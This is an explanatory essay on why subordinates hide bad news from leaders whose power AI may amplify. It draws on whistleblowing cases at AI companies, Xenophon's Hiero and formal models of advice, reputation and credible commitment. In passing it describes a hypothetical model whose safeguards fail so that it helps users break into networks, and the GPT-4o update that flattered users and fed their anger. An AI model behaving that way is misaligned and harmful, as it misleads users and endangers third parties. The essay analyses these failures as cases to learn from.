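# How leaders with AI-amplified power can get honest information from subordinates

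## Why bad news does not reach the top

People who run governments, armies and companies depend on subordinates to tell them what is going wrong. Subordinates often hold back because the person who most needs the information can also punish them for bringing it. Rulers have complained of this since antiquity, and political scientists, economists, psychologists and accident investigators have each studied part of it. Artificial intelligence (AI) may let some leaders do with machines what once required many people's cooperation, and it may give the people who remain more to fear.

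### A fault found two weeks before launch

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company finds a serious fault in a new model two weeks before its launch. In long conversations, the model's safeguards fail and it helps users break into computer networks. The researcher is fairly sure of the result, and fixing the fault would take at least a month. Nobody else has noticed it, and the chief executive has promised the launch date to customers and investors.

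A subordinate who reports bad news may lose her job, and at a leading AI company that job can come with a fortune in stock. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. At least 400 early hires with $100 million or more pull that average up. Staff other than the founders could sell a tenth of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, so most of the money stayed tied to the company for some time. A recent recruit may own nothing yet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026 after four months there, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that the company's stock vests (becomes the employee's to keep) only after six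 months.

The researcher would lose her unvested equity if she were dismissed. But a late launch could also lower the value of the shares she keeps, and a promise not to punish her would not prevent that loss. Coxon made a related point, saying that someone without Anthropic equity had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

A subordinate who reports bad news may also be penalized in ways that don't affect her pay. Her manager may leave her out of meetings or give the next interesting project to someone more agreeable. An insider at an AI company told the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, that a formal report would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" (*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, 2025). The initiative does not say how many insiders it interviewed, and people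 who talk to such a group may be warier than their colleagues. Still, the fear is reasonable, and this sort of harm is the hardest to prove.

The company's possible losses from her silence are larger. Fixing the fault before the launch means a month's delay and an embarrassing announcement. Left until afterwards, it may lead to break-ins at other companies, lawsuits, an emergency withdrawal of the model and the loss of customers' trust. The chief executive also loses the chance to hold back one feature or limit the first release, which even an executive determined to keep the date might have done. But any harm from speaking up falls on the researcher, while nearly all the benefits go to the company and to strangers.

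A chief executive who repeatedly tells staff "My door is open" does little to reassure an employee who has bad news. An executive who would thank her and one who would quietly sideline her can say it equally easily, so the words don't help her tell which one she works for. They also offer access, which she already had. She wants to know what will happen in six months, when the launch has slipped and the manager whose team built the model writes her review. The chief executive may be sincere today and still not control what happens then.

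Earlier cases don't help her much either. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported that the researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives the company's reason as a "breach of trust". A colleague may have to decide whether to speak up without knowing which account is right.

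### Terms

A *leader* here is the person who decides and can punish, and a *subordinate* is the person who knows something the leader needs to know. The terms describe a relationship rather than a rank, so one person can be both. In the example, the researcher's manager is her leader and the chief executive's subordinate, and the news may go no further than the manager.

*Bad news* is accurate information that the leader wishes were false, such as a failed safety test before a launch. A false alarm does not count, but a researcher cannot always tell the two apart before she reports, which gives her another reason to wait. *Retaliation* is any harm that someone suffers because they reported, from dismissal to a stalled career. Most disputes are about whether the report caused the harm. Companies reorganize teams and managers write poor reviews for many other reasons, and a leader who wants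 to retaliate can usually use one of these as an explanation.

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because the person who made it cannot break it or would lose too much by breaking it. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of research on dictatorship, Egorov and Sonin (2024) give the example of England, where the crown gave up authority over the standing army to parliament after the Glorious Revolution. The new monarch's promises became easier to believe because the monarch had less power to break them. They argue that authoritarian rulers have more trouble making credible commitments because their power is less constrained. The same reasoning applies to an open-door policy, since a chief executive who can overrule everyone in the company can also go back on a promise that employees may speak freely.

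### Not knowing, staying silent, being ignored

Even when a researcher can always speak directly to the chief executive, a faulty product can reach the public in three ways. Nobody may run the test that would reveal the fault, the researcher may find the fault and say nothing, or she may report it and the chief executive may launch anyway. Outsiders see the same result in each case, and a leader who later says "I was not aware" may be describing either of the first two.

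A real launch shows two of these failures together. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the reason. The company weighed their unease against the favorable results and launched. Three days after completing the release, it began to withdraw the update, and it later called the launch the wrong decision.

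So OpenAI did not know the main fact, and it overruled the people who had sensed part of it. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear, although a company's own account is weak evidence on that point. OpenAI's remedies fit the failures it described. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to let testers' judgment block a launch even when the numbers look good. Neither remedy would help a researcher who has already found the fault and is afraid to mention it, so leaders whose subordinates fear them need other remedies.

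The chance that the company deals with a serious fault in time is *d* × *r* × *a*, where *d* is the chance that someone discovers the fault before launch, *r* is the chance that the discoverer reports it, and *a* is the chance that the leader acts on the report. With invented values of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5, the result is 0.1. A perfect remedy for silence would raise *r* to 1 but the result only to 0.4, because the leader would still disregard half of the reports.

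In practice the three numbers also affect one another. A team that fears a bad result may not run the test, and a researcher who expects the chief executive to launch regardless has little reason to risk her career by reporting a problem. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found something like this among well-known whistleblowers. Many had to overcome doubt that anyone would act on their report, fear of retaliation, and social pressure; each obstacle appeared in 40% to 80% of the cases. All 30 people eventually spoke up, and the doubt may well be stronger among those who never did. A leader who ignores reports therefore discourages future ones.

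### Xenophon's tyrant

The Athenian writer Xenophon described the problem in the fourth century BC in *Hiero*, an imaginary conversation set around 474 BC between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse in Sicily. Hiero has been both a private citizen and a ruler, so Simonides asks him which life is more pleasant. Simonides expects him to say the ruler's, and points out that courtiers praise everything a tyrant says and does and that nobody insults him to his face.

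In Xenophon's telling, Hiero gets no pleasure from his courtiers' silence or their praise. He knows that the silent ones think ill of him, and the praise sounds like flattery. Simonides concedes that praise is sweetest from people who are free. Hiero later adds that frightened people imitate affection as closely as they can, and that plots against tyrants come most often from those who make the greatest show of loving them.

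Hiero complains about lost enjoyment, but he has also lost information. If his courtiers praise good and bad plans alike, their praise cannot help him tell one from the other. Silence works the same way, as a rough calculation for the launch example shows. Suppose the chief executive puts the chance of a serious fault at 10%, and the staff find 80% of such faults and never raise false alarms. The launch date approaches and nobody has objected. If the staff report every fault they find, the executive can lower the estimate to about 2%. If they report only one in four, the chance of a fault is still about 8%, and if they report none, it remains at 10%. The executive hears no objections in any of these cases. An executive who believes the staff report every fault they find, when they report only one in four, launches at nearly four times the risk he or she has in mind.

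A ruler's own fear also limits whom he can ask. Hiero says tyrants can recognize brave, wise and upright people as well as anyone, but fear them: the brave might strike for freedom, the wise might plot, and the public might want the upright as rulers instead. Tyrants therefore get rid of such people and must employ the unjust, the vicious and the servile. Egorov and Sonin find much the same pattern in modern dictatorships, whose rulers tend to end up badly informed and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. They add that a ruler cannot easily solve this by finding better sources. A free press would inform the ruler, but it would tell citizens the same things, including how many others are discontented. Sources the ruler controls may be unreliable. This is close to the economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma", in which repression hides from a ruler what people really think.

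*Hiero* is a work of literature, and Simonides spends its second half disputing the tyrant's gloom and advising him on how to rule better. It shows that the complaint is old, but not how common the condition was. A company is also much milder than Syracuse, since a researcher can resign, as Coxon did, without being executed. But her resignation still removes one of the people most willing to object, a loss Hiero would have recognized.

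### What AI may change

AI-amplified power is power over people or events that a leader holds because AI systems do work, watch people or enforce orders that once needed many willing humans. Leaders with this power may need fewer willing people. "No dictator rules alone", as Egorov and Sonin put it, and a ruler or executive who depends on soldiers, clerks or engineers has some reason to keep them content and hear them out. How far AI weakens that dependence is still disputed. Leaders may also be able to watch the remaining people more closely. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, quotes a researcher at Coworker, a workers' organization, who says that AI and data science let employers compile "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict what they will do. AI companies may already do something similar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI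 reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security staff give published leaks to a version of the chatbot that can read employees' messages and email and suggests where each leak may have come from. That report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. But a researcher who has heard of it may hesitate to write to a colleague about a fault, and people often need to ask a colleague to find out whether a worry is sound.

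### Why silence is hard to study

If the researcher says nothing and the fault never causes visible harm, no document will show that she knew. A quarter without safety reports may mean that the product was sound, that nobody tested it, or that everyone was afraid to report problems. Anyone who studies silence has to do it indirectly, and each method misses something.

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of these people met with retaliation, and between 43% and 57% saw their careers suffer. The figures are ranges because the record is sometimes incomplete. They are not the researcher's own odds, because everyone in the sample reported successfully and became well known for it. The figures may be too high because retaliation makes a better news story than a quiet correction, or too low because employers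 who crush a complaint early may keep it off such lists. Beri and Baker also note that cases in which nobody reported the wrongdoing often never become public.

Other methods have different gaps. A formal model can predict what a frightened but calculating subordinate would do, but not how many real people resemble that subordinate. Government archives sometimes let historians compare what officials reported with what was true, but mostly in cases where the difference grew too large to hide. In an experiment, researchers know exactly what each participant knew, so they can count how often people withheld information, but they cannot threaten anyone's career. Surveys reach people with real careers, but some of them will be as afraid to answer honestly as they are to speak up to their boss. Accident inquiries can compel testimony, but only after an accident, so they miss the cases where silence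 did no harm. Reporting systems count the reports people submit, and a rise in that number may mean that there are more faults or that people are less afraid to report them.

Averaging the results makes little sense because laboratory studies measure how many people keep quiet, while surveys measure how many admit to having kept quiet. A large sample does not correct for what a method misses. Agreement between methods that miss different things is stronger evidence, but readers can see it only by first looking at each kind of evidence separately.

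## Models of why subordinates hide bad news

Economists and political scientists have built simple models of why a subordinate would hide a fault from a leader, and how much the leader can work out anyway. These models leave out most of what happens in a real organization. The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a column by a co-author of one of the models, compares that model to the "toy models" of the atom in school physics, which give a rough idea of how something works but are often useless for precise forecasts.

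### What a leader can learn from silence

The launch example uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to estimate what a chief executive can infer from silence. In a group of 100 products about to launch, 20 have a serious fault. Each product has a subordinate who knows whether it is faulty, reports a fault only 30% of the time, and never raises a false alarm. The leaders therefore get six reports and hear nothing about the other 94 products, 14 of which are faulty. So a leader who hears nothing should lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 15% (14 in 94).

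If *p* is the chance of a fault beforehand and *r* is the chance that a subordinate would report it, the chance of a fault after the subordinate stays silent is *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *pr*). Asking more people helps only if they decide separately whether to report. If the chance of a fault starts at 20%, and three subordinates who know the facts would each independently report it 30% of the time, silence from all three lowers the chance to about 8%. But if a shared fear of the leader determines whether all three speak or stay silent, their silence is no more informative than one person's, and the chance stays near 15%.

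The leader also has to know *r*, which is difficult when concealed faults are discovered only after they cause trouble. False alarms are another problem. If subordinates wrongly reported a fault in 5% of the sound products, four of the ten reports would be mistaken, and a leader used to this might start to ignore them all.

A leader might try to solve the problem by refusing to launch anything without a test report. Whether this works depends on a distinction in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* between models in which people can withhold facts but not fake them and models in which they can say whatever they like. If nobody can fake a test report, the subordinates with sound products will all produce one, and the leader can infer a fault wherever the report is missing. The inference fails if the leader can't tell whether anyone ran the test. A researcher who finds a fault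 that nobody asked her to look for can keep quiet about it, because the leader isn't expecting a report on it.

### Losing news on the way up

In a large organization, bad news usually has to pass through several managers. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that hierarchies distort information as it moves up. If each of five levels passes bad news on 80% of the time, the chance that it reaches the leader is 0.8⁵, or about a third. A leader whose managers are all fairly honest is therefore hardly better informed than one who relies on a single subordinate who reports 30% of bad news. For 80% of bad news to reach the leader, each level would have to pass on nearly 96% of what it receives.

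Managers can also soften bad news instead of stopping it. If a researcher says that a repair will take five weeks, and each of five managers cuts the estimate by a fifth before passing it on, the leader hears that it will take 11 or 12 days. This may do more harm than silence, because the leader thinks they have heard the truth.

The multiplication assumes that the managers decide independently. If they all pass on the same mild news and stop the same alarming news, as much as 80% could reach the leader, but the missing 20% would be the news the leader most needed.

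A leader who knew that every manager cut estimates by a fifth could reverse the cuts. But managers who expected this could cut more deeply, and the leader would then have to correct for that too.

### Messages that cost nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can get through when a leader second-guesses a subordinate's report. In the standard version of their model, the subordinate knows a number *t*, which the leader thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose *t* is how ready a product is. The leader chooses *y*, how widely to release it, and wants *y* to match *t*, so the leader's loss is (*y* − *t*)². The subordinate wants a somewhat wider release, perhaps because her bonus depends on sales, so her loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is her bias. Both know *b*. She can send any message without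 penalty, and the leader can't check it.

Complete honesty won't last under these conditions. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the leader believes every message. A subordinate whose product is at 0.5 will say 0.6 and get the release she wants. The leader can foresee this and will stop taking her messages literally.

She can still make a vaguer statement that the leader has reason to believe. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the simplest case, in which she says only whether the product's readiness is below or above some cutoff *c*. On hearing "below", the leader chooses the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. On hearing "above", the leader chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. A subordinate whose product sits exactly at the cutoff must find these two releases equally good, since otherwise subordinates close to the cutoff would lie. Her ideal release, *c* + *b*, must therefore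 lie halfway between them:

*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the leader chooses 0.15 after "below 0.3" and 0.65 after "above 0.3". A subordinate at 0.25 would like a release of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she admits the bad news. At 0.35 she would like 0.45, so she says "above 0.3". These two crude messages reduce the leader's average squared error by 63% compared with having no advice. The bad news is the more precise message because it covers a narrower range, while "above 0.3" covers everything from barely usable products to excellent ones. A subordinate with a very poor product doesn't say "above 0.3" because the leader would respond with a much larger release than she wants.

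More detailed advice requires a smaller bias. The subordinate can use *k* different messages only if *b* is less than 1/[2*k*(*k* − 1)], so a bias of 0.05 allows three. With a bias between 1/12 and 1/4, she can use only two. At 1/4 the cutoff reaches zero, and she can convey nothing. A small bias doesn't guarantee communication, since a leader who ignores all advice and a subordinate who always says the same thing each have no reason to change. Both would on average do better with the most detailed messages her bias allows, so the subordinate also loses when the leader cannot believe her.

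In Crawford and Sobel's model, a subordinate who isn't afraid of the leader will still hide information if their aims differ. Fear can add to this difference, which the model calls bias. If the leader blames the subordinate for every delay, the subordinate will want a wider release than before, and a rise in her bias from 0.1 to 0.25 would make her advice worthless. The model doesn't cover a leader who punishes her for the message itself, whatever happens to the launch, because it assumes that a message affects her only through the leader's decision.

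The limits on advice also depend on the adviser sending a single message over a channel that makes no errors. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that a small chance of a random transmission error can leave both sides better off for almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in just one of two situations, so the receiver knows which situation holds if it arrives, but otherwise can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This uncertainty lets the sender and receiver communicate when they couldn't have with a reliable pigeon.

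Advice can go wrong even when adviser and leader want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the leader's preferences, except that the adviser gives no weight to what the leader would gain by rejecting every proposal. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the leader, the adviser slants the recommendation toward projects that look better, even if both would be better off with another. A researcher might likewise recommend a quick patch because she expects the chief executive to reject a full repair and launch the product unchanged.

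### Pay that rewards agreement

Some firms pay their staff in a way that encourages agreement. A firm wants a worker to investigate a question carefully, but it often can't observe her effort or check her answer. It may therefore ask her supervisor to judge the answer, and he may have little to compare it with except his own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that such subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions. This incentive can arise without any threats, as a by-product of the firm's attempt to make people work.

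An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A supervisor has a hunch about whether a product is faulty, and such hunches are right 70% of the time. The researcher earns a bonus if her finding matches the hunch. If she doesn't know what the supervisor thinks, her best option is to run the test and report the result, which earns her the bonus 70% of the time. Then she overhears the supervisor say that the product is fine. Now she can be sure of the bonus by agreeing, without running the test. The supervisor may take her agreement as confirmation when she has only repeated his view. Supervisors can reduce the problem by not sharing their opinions until they have the report, though staff will still try to guess them.

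Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to offer no incentive pay, to keep its workers honest. He also found that the desire to conform tends to centralize decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty. Under the best possible contracts, which they call integrity contracts, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. If they are right, yes men are a sign of badly designed pay. An employer would still have to find the right contract, and much of what a subordinate hopes for, such as the next interesting project, may depend on a manager's opinion rather than on any contract.

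Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that firms full of yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face little or no such pressure. Competition may well make yes men rarer in business, but bankruptcy comes after the bad decisions, so it does little to help a leader learn of a fault before launch.

### Choosing advisers who know less

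A leader can also end up ignorant by hiring people who are bad at finding things out. Egorov and Sonin modeled this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* and give a simplified version in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026). A dictator faces a challenge, such as a coup. The challenge is weak with probability θ, and otherwise it is strong enough to succeed if his chief adviser changes sides. The adviser always recognizes a strong challenge but recognizes a weak one only with probability λ, which measures his competence. When the adviser mistakes a weak challenge for a strong one, the dictator wastes resources defending himself.

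The challenger offers the adviser a bribe *B* to change sides. If the challenge really is strong, the dictator falls and the adviser keeps the bribe. If it turns out to be weak, the dictator survives and punishes him, at a cost to him of *L*. An adviser who believes the challenge is strong will therefore accept if

*B* > *L*(1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ).

When weak and strong challenges are equally likely, this condition becomes *B* > *L*(1 − λ). An adviser who recognizes only 20% of weak challenges will change sides only for a bribe worth more than 80% of the punishment. For one who recognizes 90%, the bribe need only exceed 10% of the punishment, because a challenge that looks strong to him is strong about 91% of the time. The less competent adviser is loyal because he can't tell who will win. A competent adviser would be less of a threat if the dictator could punish traitors after his fall, but by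 then the dictator has no power.

A dictator who worries about coups thus has some reason to prefer an adviser who is worse at judging danger. In the launch example, this would lower *d*, the chance that anyone discovers the fault, and encouraging people to speak up would not raise it. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that the problem can be self-reinforcing. Repression makes an overthrow less likely but gives the ruler more to lose from one, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and his decisions get worse.

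The result changes somewhat if the adviser wants to rule. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model, built with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the threat comes from the adviser, who may become the next ruler. Rulers in this model generally choose someone neither too able nor too inept, and some are so incompetent that they are afraid to have a deputy at all. A more able ruler can risk a more able adviser. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied on the talented İsmet İnönü for most of his presidency of Turkey, but he regards such partnerships as exceptions.

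It is unclear how much of this applies to companies. Courts can enforce a contract after a chief executive has left, which weakens the reason for hiring poor advisers. Egorov and Sonin nevertheless think Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers may have surrounded himself with incompetent loyalists because Goldman Sachs's board members had ousted their chief executive, Jon Corzine, in 1999. This is a guess about Fuld's motives, but executives do know that boards sometimes oust chief executives.

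### When the dictator's dilemma exists

The dictator's dilemma, as Wintrobe describes it, concerns the public as well as advisers. He inferred that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid, because repression hides discontent. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) accept that repression hides discontent, but point out that it also makes a revolt cheaper to put down, since the ruler is already paying the security forces. Whether a harsher ruler is less safe depends on which effect is larger.

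In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see how the public behaves. People always show support for a popular ruler and sometimes for an unpopular one, more often as repression increases. The ruler then decides whether to mobilize the security forces, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilized.

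If the public shows open discontent, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, and he mobilizes. He can face a dilemma only when people cheer. The table shows that case with invented numbers. The ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, holding power is worth 1 to either side, and a challenge lowers the opposition's payoff by 0.3. The opposition will therefore challenge a ruler who has not mobilized if it believes the chance that he is unpopular is above 30%.

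| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler they cheer is unpopular | Cost of mobilizing | Outcome when people cheer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 23% | 0.8 | The opposition does nothing, and the ruler is safe without mobilizing |
| Moderate | 50% | 43% | 0.5 | The ruler gambles on not mobilizing, the opposition challenges him, and he falls 43% of the time |
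| Severe | 90% | 57% | 0.1 | The ruler mobilizes, perhaps for nothing |

A ruler faces no dilemma under mild repression, even though he may well be unpopular. Under moderate or severe repression, he must either pay for a defense he may not need or risk going without one he does need. Gehlbach et al. cite the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom a Bucharest crowd jeered days before his death in 1989, as a ruler who lost such a gamble. The moderate case can disappear if the ruler is likely enough to be popular from the start. Mild repression is not always better for the ruler, since an unpopular one then hears open discontent more often and finds it expensive to mobilize.

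The danger to the ruler also depends on what his opponents believe. If the opposition had to give up 0.5 instead of 0.3 to challenge him, a 43% chance that he was unpopular would no longer justify a challenge. The moderately repressive ruler would then be safe without mobilizing, although he would know no more about his popularity than before.

A ruler can try to change those beliefs with a partly honest election. With the table's moderate level of repression and the original cost of 0.3, his best election is one he always wins if he is popular and wins 57% of the time if he is not. A victory is then just convincing enough to deter the opposition, and his chance of survival rises from 57% to about 82%. This assumes he can commit to the election's rules in advance. In the published version of the paper, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) add that such manipulation can allow more repression,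 because it eases the dilemma repression creates.

Their reply to Wintrobe is less reassuring for a leader whose problem is a faulty product. A false show of support may deter an opposition, but it does not fix a software fault, so this leader loses information through fear and gets no protection in return.

### How distortion builds up

Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, modeled how bad information accumulates over a ruler's time in power. The ruler has a target, such as a level of production. Let *v* be the gap between the true result and the target, negative for a shortfall, and let *e* be the part of the gap that advisers conceal. The ruler sees only *v* − *e*. Suppose the plan is 100 tons, the country produces 80, and the advisers report 95. The ruler then orders a remedy for a shortfall of 5 tons when the real one is 20. In the simplest version, the two quantities change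 over time as follows:

d*v* = α(*e* − *v*)d*t* + σd*W*

d*e* = −*k* *g*(*e*, *v*)d*t*.

Here α is the speed at which the ruler's orders take effect, and σd*W* represents random events such as bad weather. *k* sets how fast advisers' reports deteriorate, and *g* makes the deception grow faster when the country is further from its target. Putkaradze assumes that *g* is never negative, so advisers never become more truthful. The reasoning is that an adviser who reported 95 tons last month and 80 this month would have to explain the sudden fall.

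In Putkaradze's simulations, the country's shortfall from its target shrinks by roughly a factor of ten in a new ruler's first year, while the advisers are still fairly honest. It then widens again, and after twelve and a half years it is several times its original size. The ruler thinks things are going tolerably well throughout, because the concealment grows almost as fast as the shortfall. Without random events, a country ahead of its target would stay out of trouble, but in the model bad luck usually pushes it into a shortfall within months. Averaging several advisers' reports does not help, because the reports all drift in the same direction.

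The model's timing deserves little weight because Putkaradze chose the pace of deception partly by assuming that democracies replace their leaders after eight to ten years because a government takes about that long to go bad. A comparison with Soviet grain figures for 1928 to 1940 adds only modest support, since Putkaradze could adjust several of the model's parameters to fit that one series, and the figures don't record what Stalin's advisers told him.

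Most of the decline follows from the assumption that advisers can never scale back a lie. When Putkaradze lets them quietly reduce the deception while the true gap is small, many of the simulated regimes stay close to their targets for decades, although a run of shocks can still push some of them away. A ruler might try to make it easier for advisers to scale back their lies by promising not to punish old ones, but this would work only if they believed him.

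## Models of when a promise not to punish is believed

A chief executive who promises not to punish employees for safety reports may later have a reason to break the promise. Making the promise has no downside at first, and it may bring a fault to light in time. Once a researcher has reported the fault, the executive keeps the information even if she is punished, and may benefit from punishing her. Punishment removes someone who could testify that the executive knew about the fault, and it discourages other employees from delaying launches. The researcher can foresee this before she reports, so she may keep quiet.

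Medieval rulers had the same problem with foreign merchants. A ruler might guarantee their safety to attract trade, but once they arrived with their goods he could gain by robbing them or letting others do it. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a study of how merchant guilds dealt with this, quotes Edward I of England, who noticed in 1283 that many merchants were staying away because his kingdom did not protect their property.

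Economists and political scientists have modeled four conditions that can make a leader's promise not to punish believable. The leader may value his reputation more than anything he would gain by punishing, share power with people who can remove him, be unable to find out who reported, or answer to an outsider who enforces the promise. False and malicious reports increase the drawbacks of all four.

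### A reputation worth keeping

Suppose that honest reports are worth *V* to a leader in each period, such as a quarter, and that if the leader punishes one reporter, nobody reports anything again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the leader gives to something in the next period compared with the same thing now. Keeping the promise preserves reports worth δ*V* next period, δ²*V* in the period after that, and so on, which adds up to δ*V*/(1 − δ). If *G* is what the leader would gain by punishing now, the leader keeps the promise when

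*G* ≤ δ*V*/(1 − δ).

If *V* is 1, the limit is 9 for a leader with a δ of 0.9 and 1 for a leader with a δ of 0.5. The patient leader will leave a reporter alone unless punishing her is worth more than nine quarters' honest reports, while the impatient leader will punish her whenever it is worth more than one quarter's honest reports.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, derived the same condition for paying a bonus. In their model, a firm wants a worker to be cooperative and innovative. No court could measure these qualities, so the firm can only promise to pay her a bonus if it is satisfied. It can later keep the bonus by falsely claiming that she did badly, but then she will never trust it again. The firm pays if *V*/*i* is at least the size of the bonus, where *V* is now the profit it expects from the relationship in each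 period and *i* is its discount rate. The two rules are identical when δ equals 1/(1 + *i*).

In one of their numerical examples, a firm with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise the ideal bonus, which is 1. At 7% the most it can credibly promise is about 0.89, and at 10% it cannot credibly promise any bonus. Promising a smaller bonus does not help at 10%, because a worker who expects a small bonus makes little effort, and the firm then has little to lose by not paying her. A leader's promise not to punish may fail just as abruptly, because a leader who offers only partial protection will get few reports and so has less reason to honor even that.

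Leaders who may soon lose their position also have less to gain from keeping a promise. If the relationship has a chance *q* of ending after each period, Baker and colleagues show that a firm with an ordinary discount rate of *i* should act as if the rate were (*i* + *q*)/(1 − *q*). At an ordinary rate of 5%, a leader sure of staying would resist a temptation worth up to 20 periods of reports. A 20% chance of losing office in each period cuts that to 3.2 periods. Many rulers face such a risk. Egorov and Sonin cite political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

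A promise not to punish is harder to believe when subordinates know when the leader will leave. In the last period, the leader has no future reports to lose and will punish whenever it is to their advantage. Subordinates expect this and keep quiet in that period whatever the leader did before, so the leader also loses nothing by punishing someone in the period before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. People seldom reason that far ahead, but they have little reason to believe what an executive who will leave in March promises about a performance review in June. The promise is more believable if the company's reputation is at stake, because the company will still need to recruit researchers under the next executive.

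The promise also weakens when the leader can get the information elsewhere. *V* is what the leader would lose without honest reports. If automated tests could supply 70% of the reports' value, *V* would fall from 1 to 0.3, and the limit at a δ of 0.9 would fall from 9 to 2.7. Baker and colleagues found that a good enough objective measure of performance can make unwritten promises impossible, because a firm can then cheat its workers and manage without their trust. Both sides may end up worse off, since the measure still misses some of what a willing worker would contribute.

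A measure too crude to use alone can have the opposite effect. Suppose an automated test is useless unless a researcher interprets its results, but raises the value of her reports from 1 to 1.4. The leader would then lose more by silencing her, so the limit rises to 12.6.

All this assumes that employees find out when the leader breaks the promise. Baker and colleagues note that their one worker could also be a series of workers who each stay one period, but only if every newcomer learns how the firm treated the earlier ones. If a leader sidelines a researcher quietly, newcomers may not learn of it. If colleagues recognize only one in three such moves as punishment, the leader risks only a third of the future value, and the limit falls from 9 to 3.

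Colleagues may not know whether a report was honest, either. If the executive dismisses someone for inventing a fault, they may see only that an employee reported a fault and was dismissed. To protect the company's reputation, the executive may have to leave liars unpunished and pay to investigate their claims. If this costs 0.4 a quarter, honest reporting is worth only 0.6 on balance, and the patient leader's limit falls to 5.4. With enough malicious reports, honest employees could therefore lose their protection too.

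### Supporters who can remove the leader

A researcher's threat to resign if she is punished may not deter the executive, because a large company can usually do without any one person. Medieval merchants were in the same position. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains that once trade had grown to its most profitable level, the last merchant to join brought the ruler almost nothing in future taxes, so the ruler could seize that merchant's goods and lose little if he never returned.

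A joint threat is harder to ignore. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, a 10% tariff instead of the 5% that Islamic law specified. The traders responded by sending their goods to Tunisia, and after a year the ruler removed the extra charge.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, modeled when supporters can hold a ruler to his promises. The ruler needs captains to fight each challenger, but between battles he can collect his revenue without them, so he is tempted to stop paying them. In Myerson's numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year (taking a year as the unit of time), and challengers arrive about once every five years. Each side has 30 captains, and the ruler has promised to pay each of his captains 2.5 a year, which leaves 15 for himself. Since he loses half of his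 battles and values later income less, his position is worth 100 to him.

If the captains never talk to one another, the ruler can gain by cheating any of them. Cheating one captain raises the value of the ruler's position to about 115. That captain will refuse to fight, but this lowers the ruler's chance of winning the next battle only from 50% to about 49%. If he cheats all 30, the value of his position rises to 360, because he keeps the whole revenue until the next challenger arrives.

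Letting the captains meet does not solve the problem if all they can do is desert the leader together, because he would still have 360 by cheating them and 100 by paying them. If they can overthrow him immediately, cheating leaves him with nothing, so paying them becomes the better choice.

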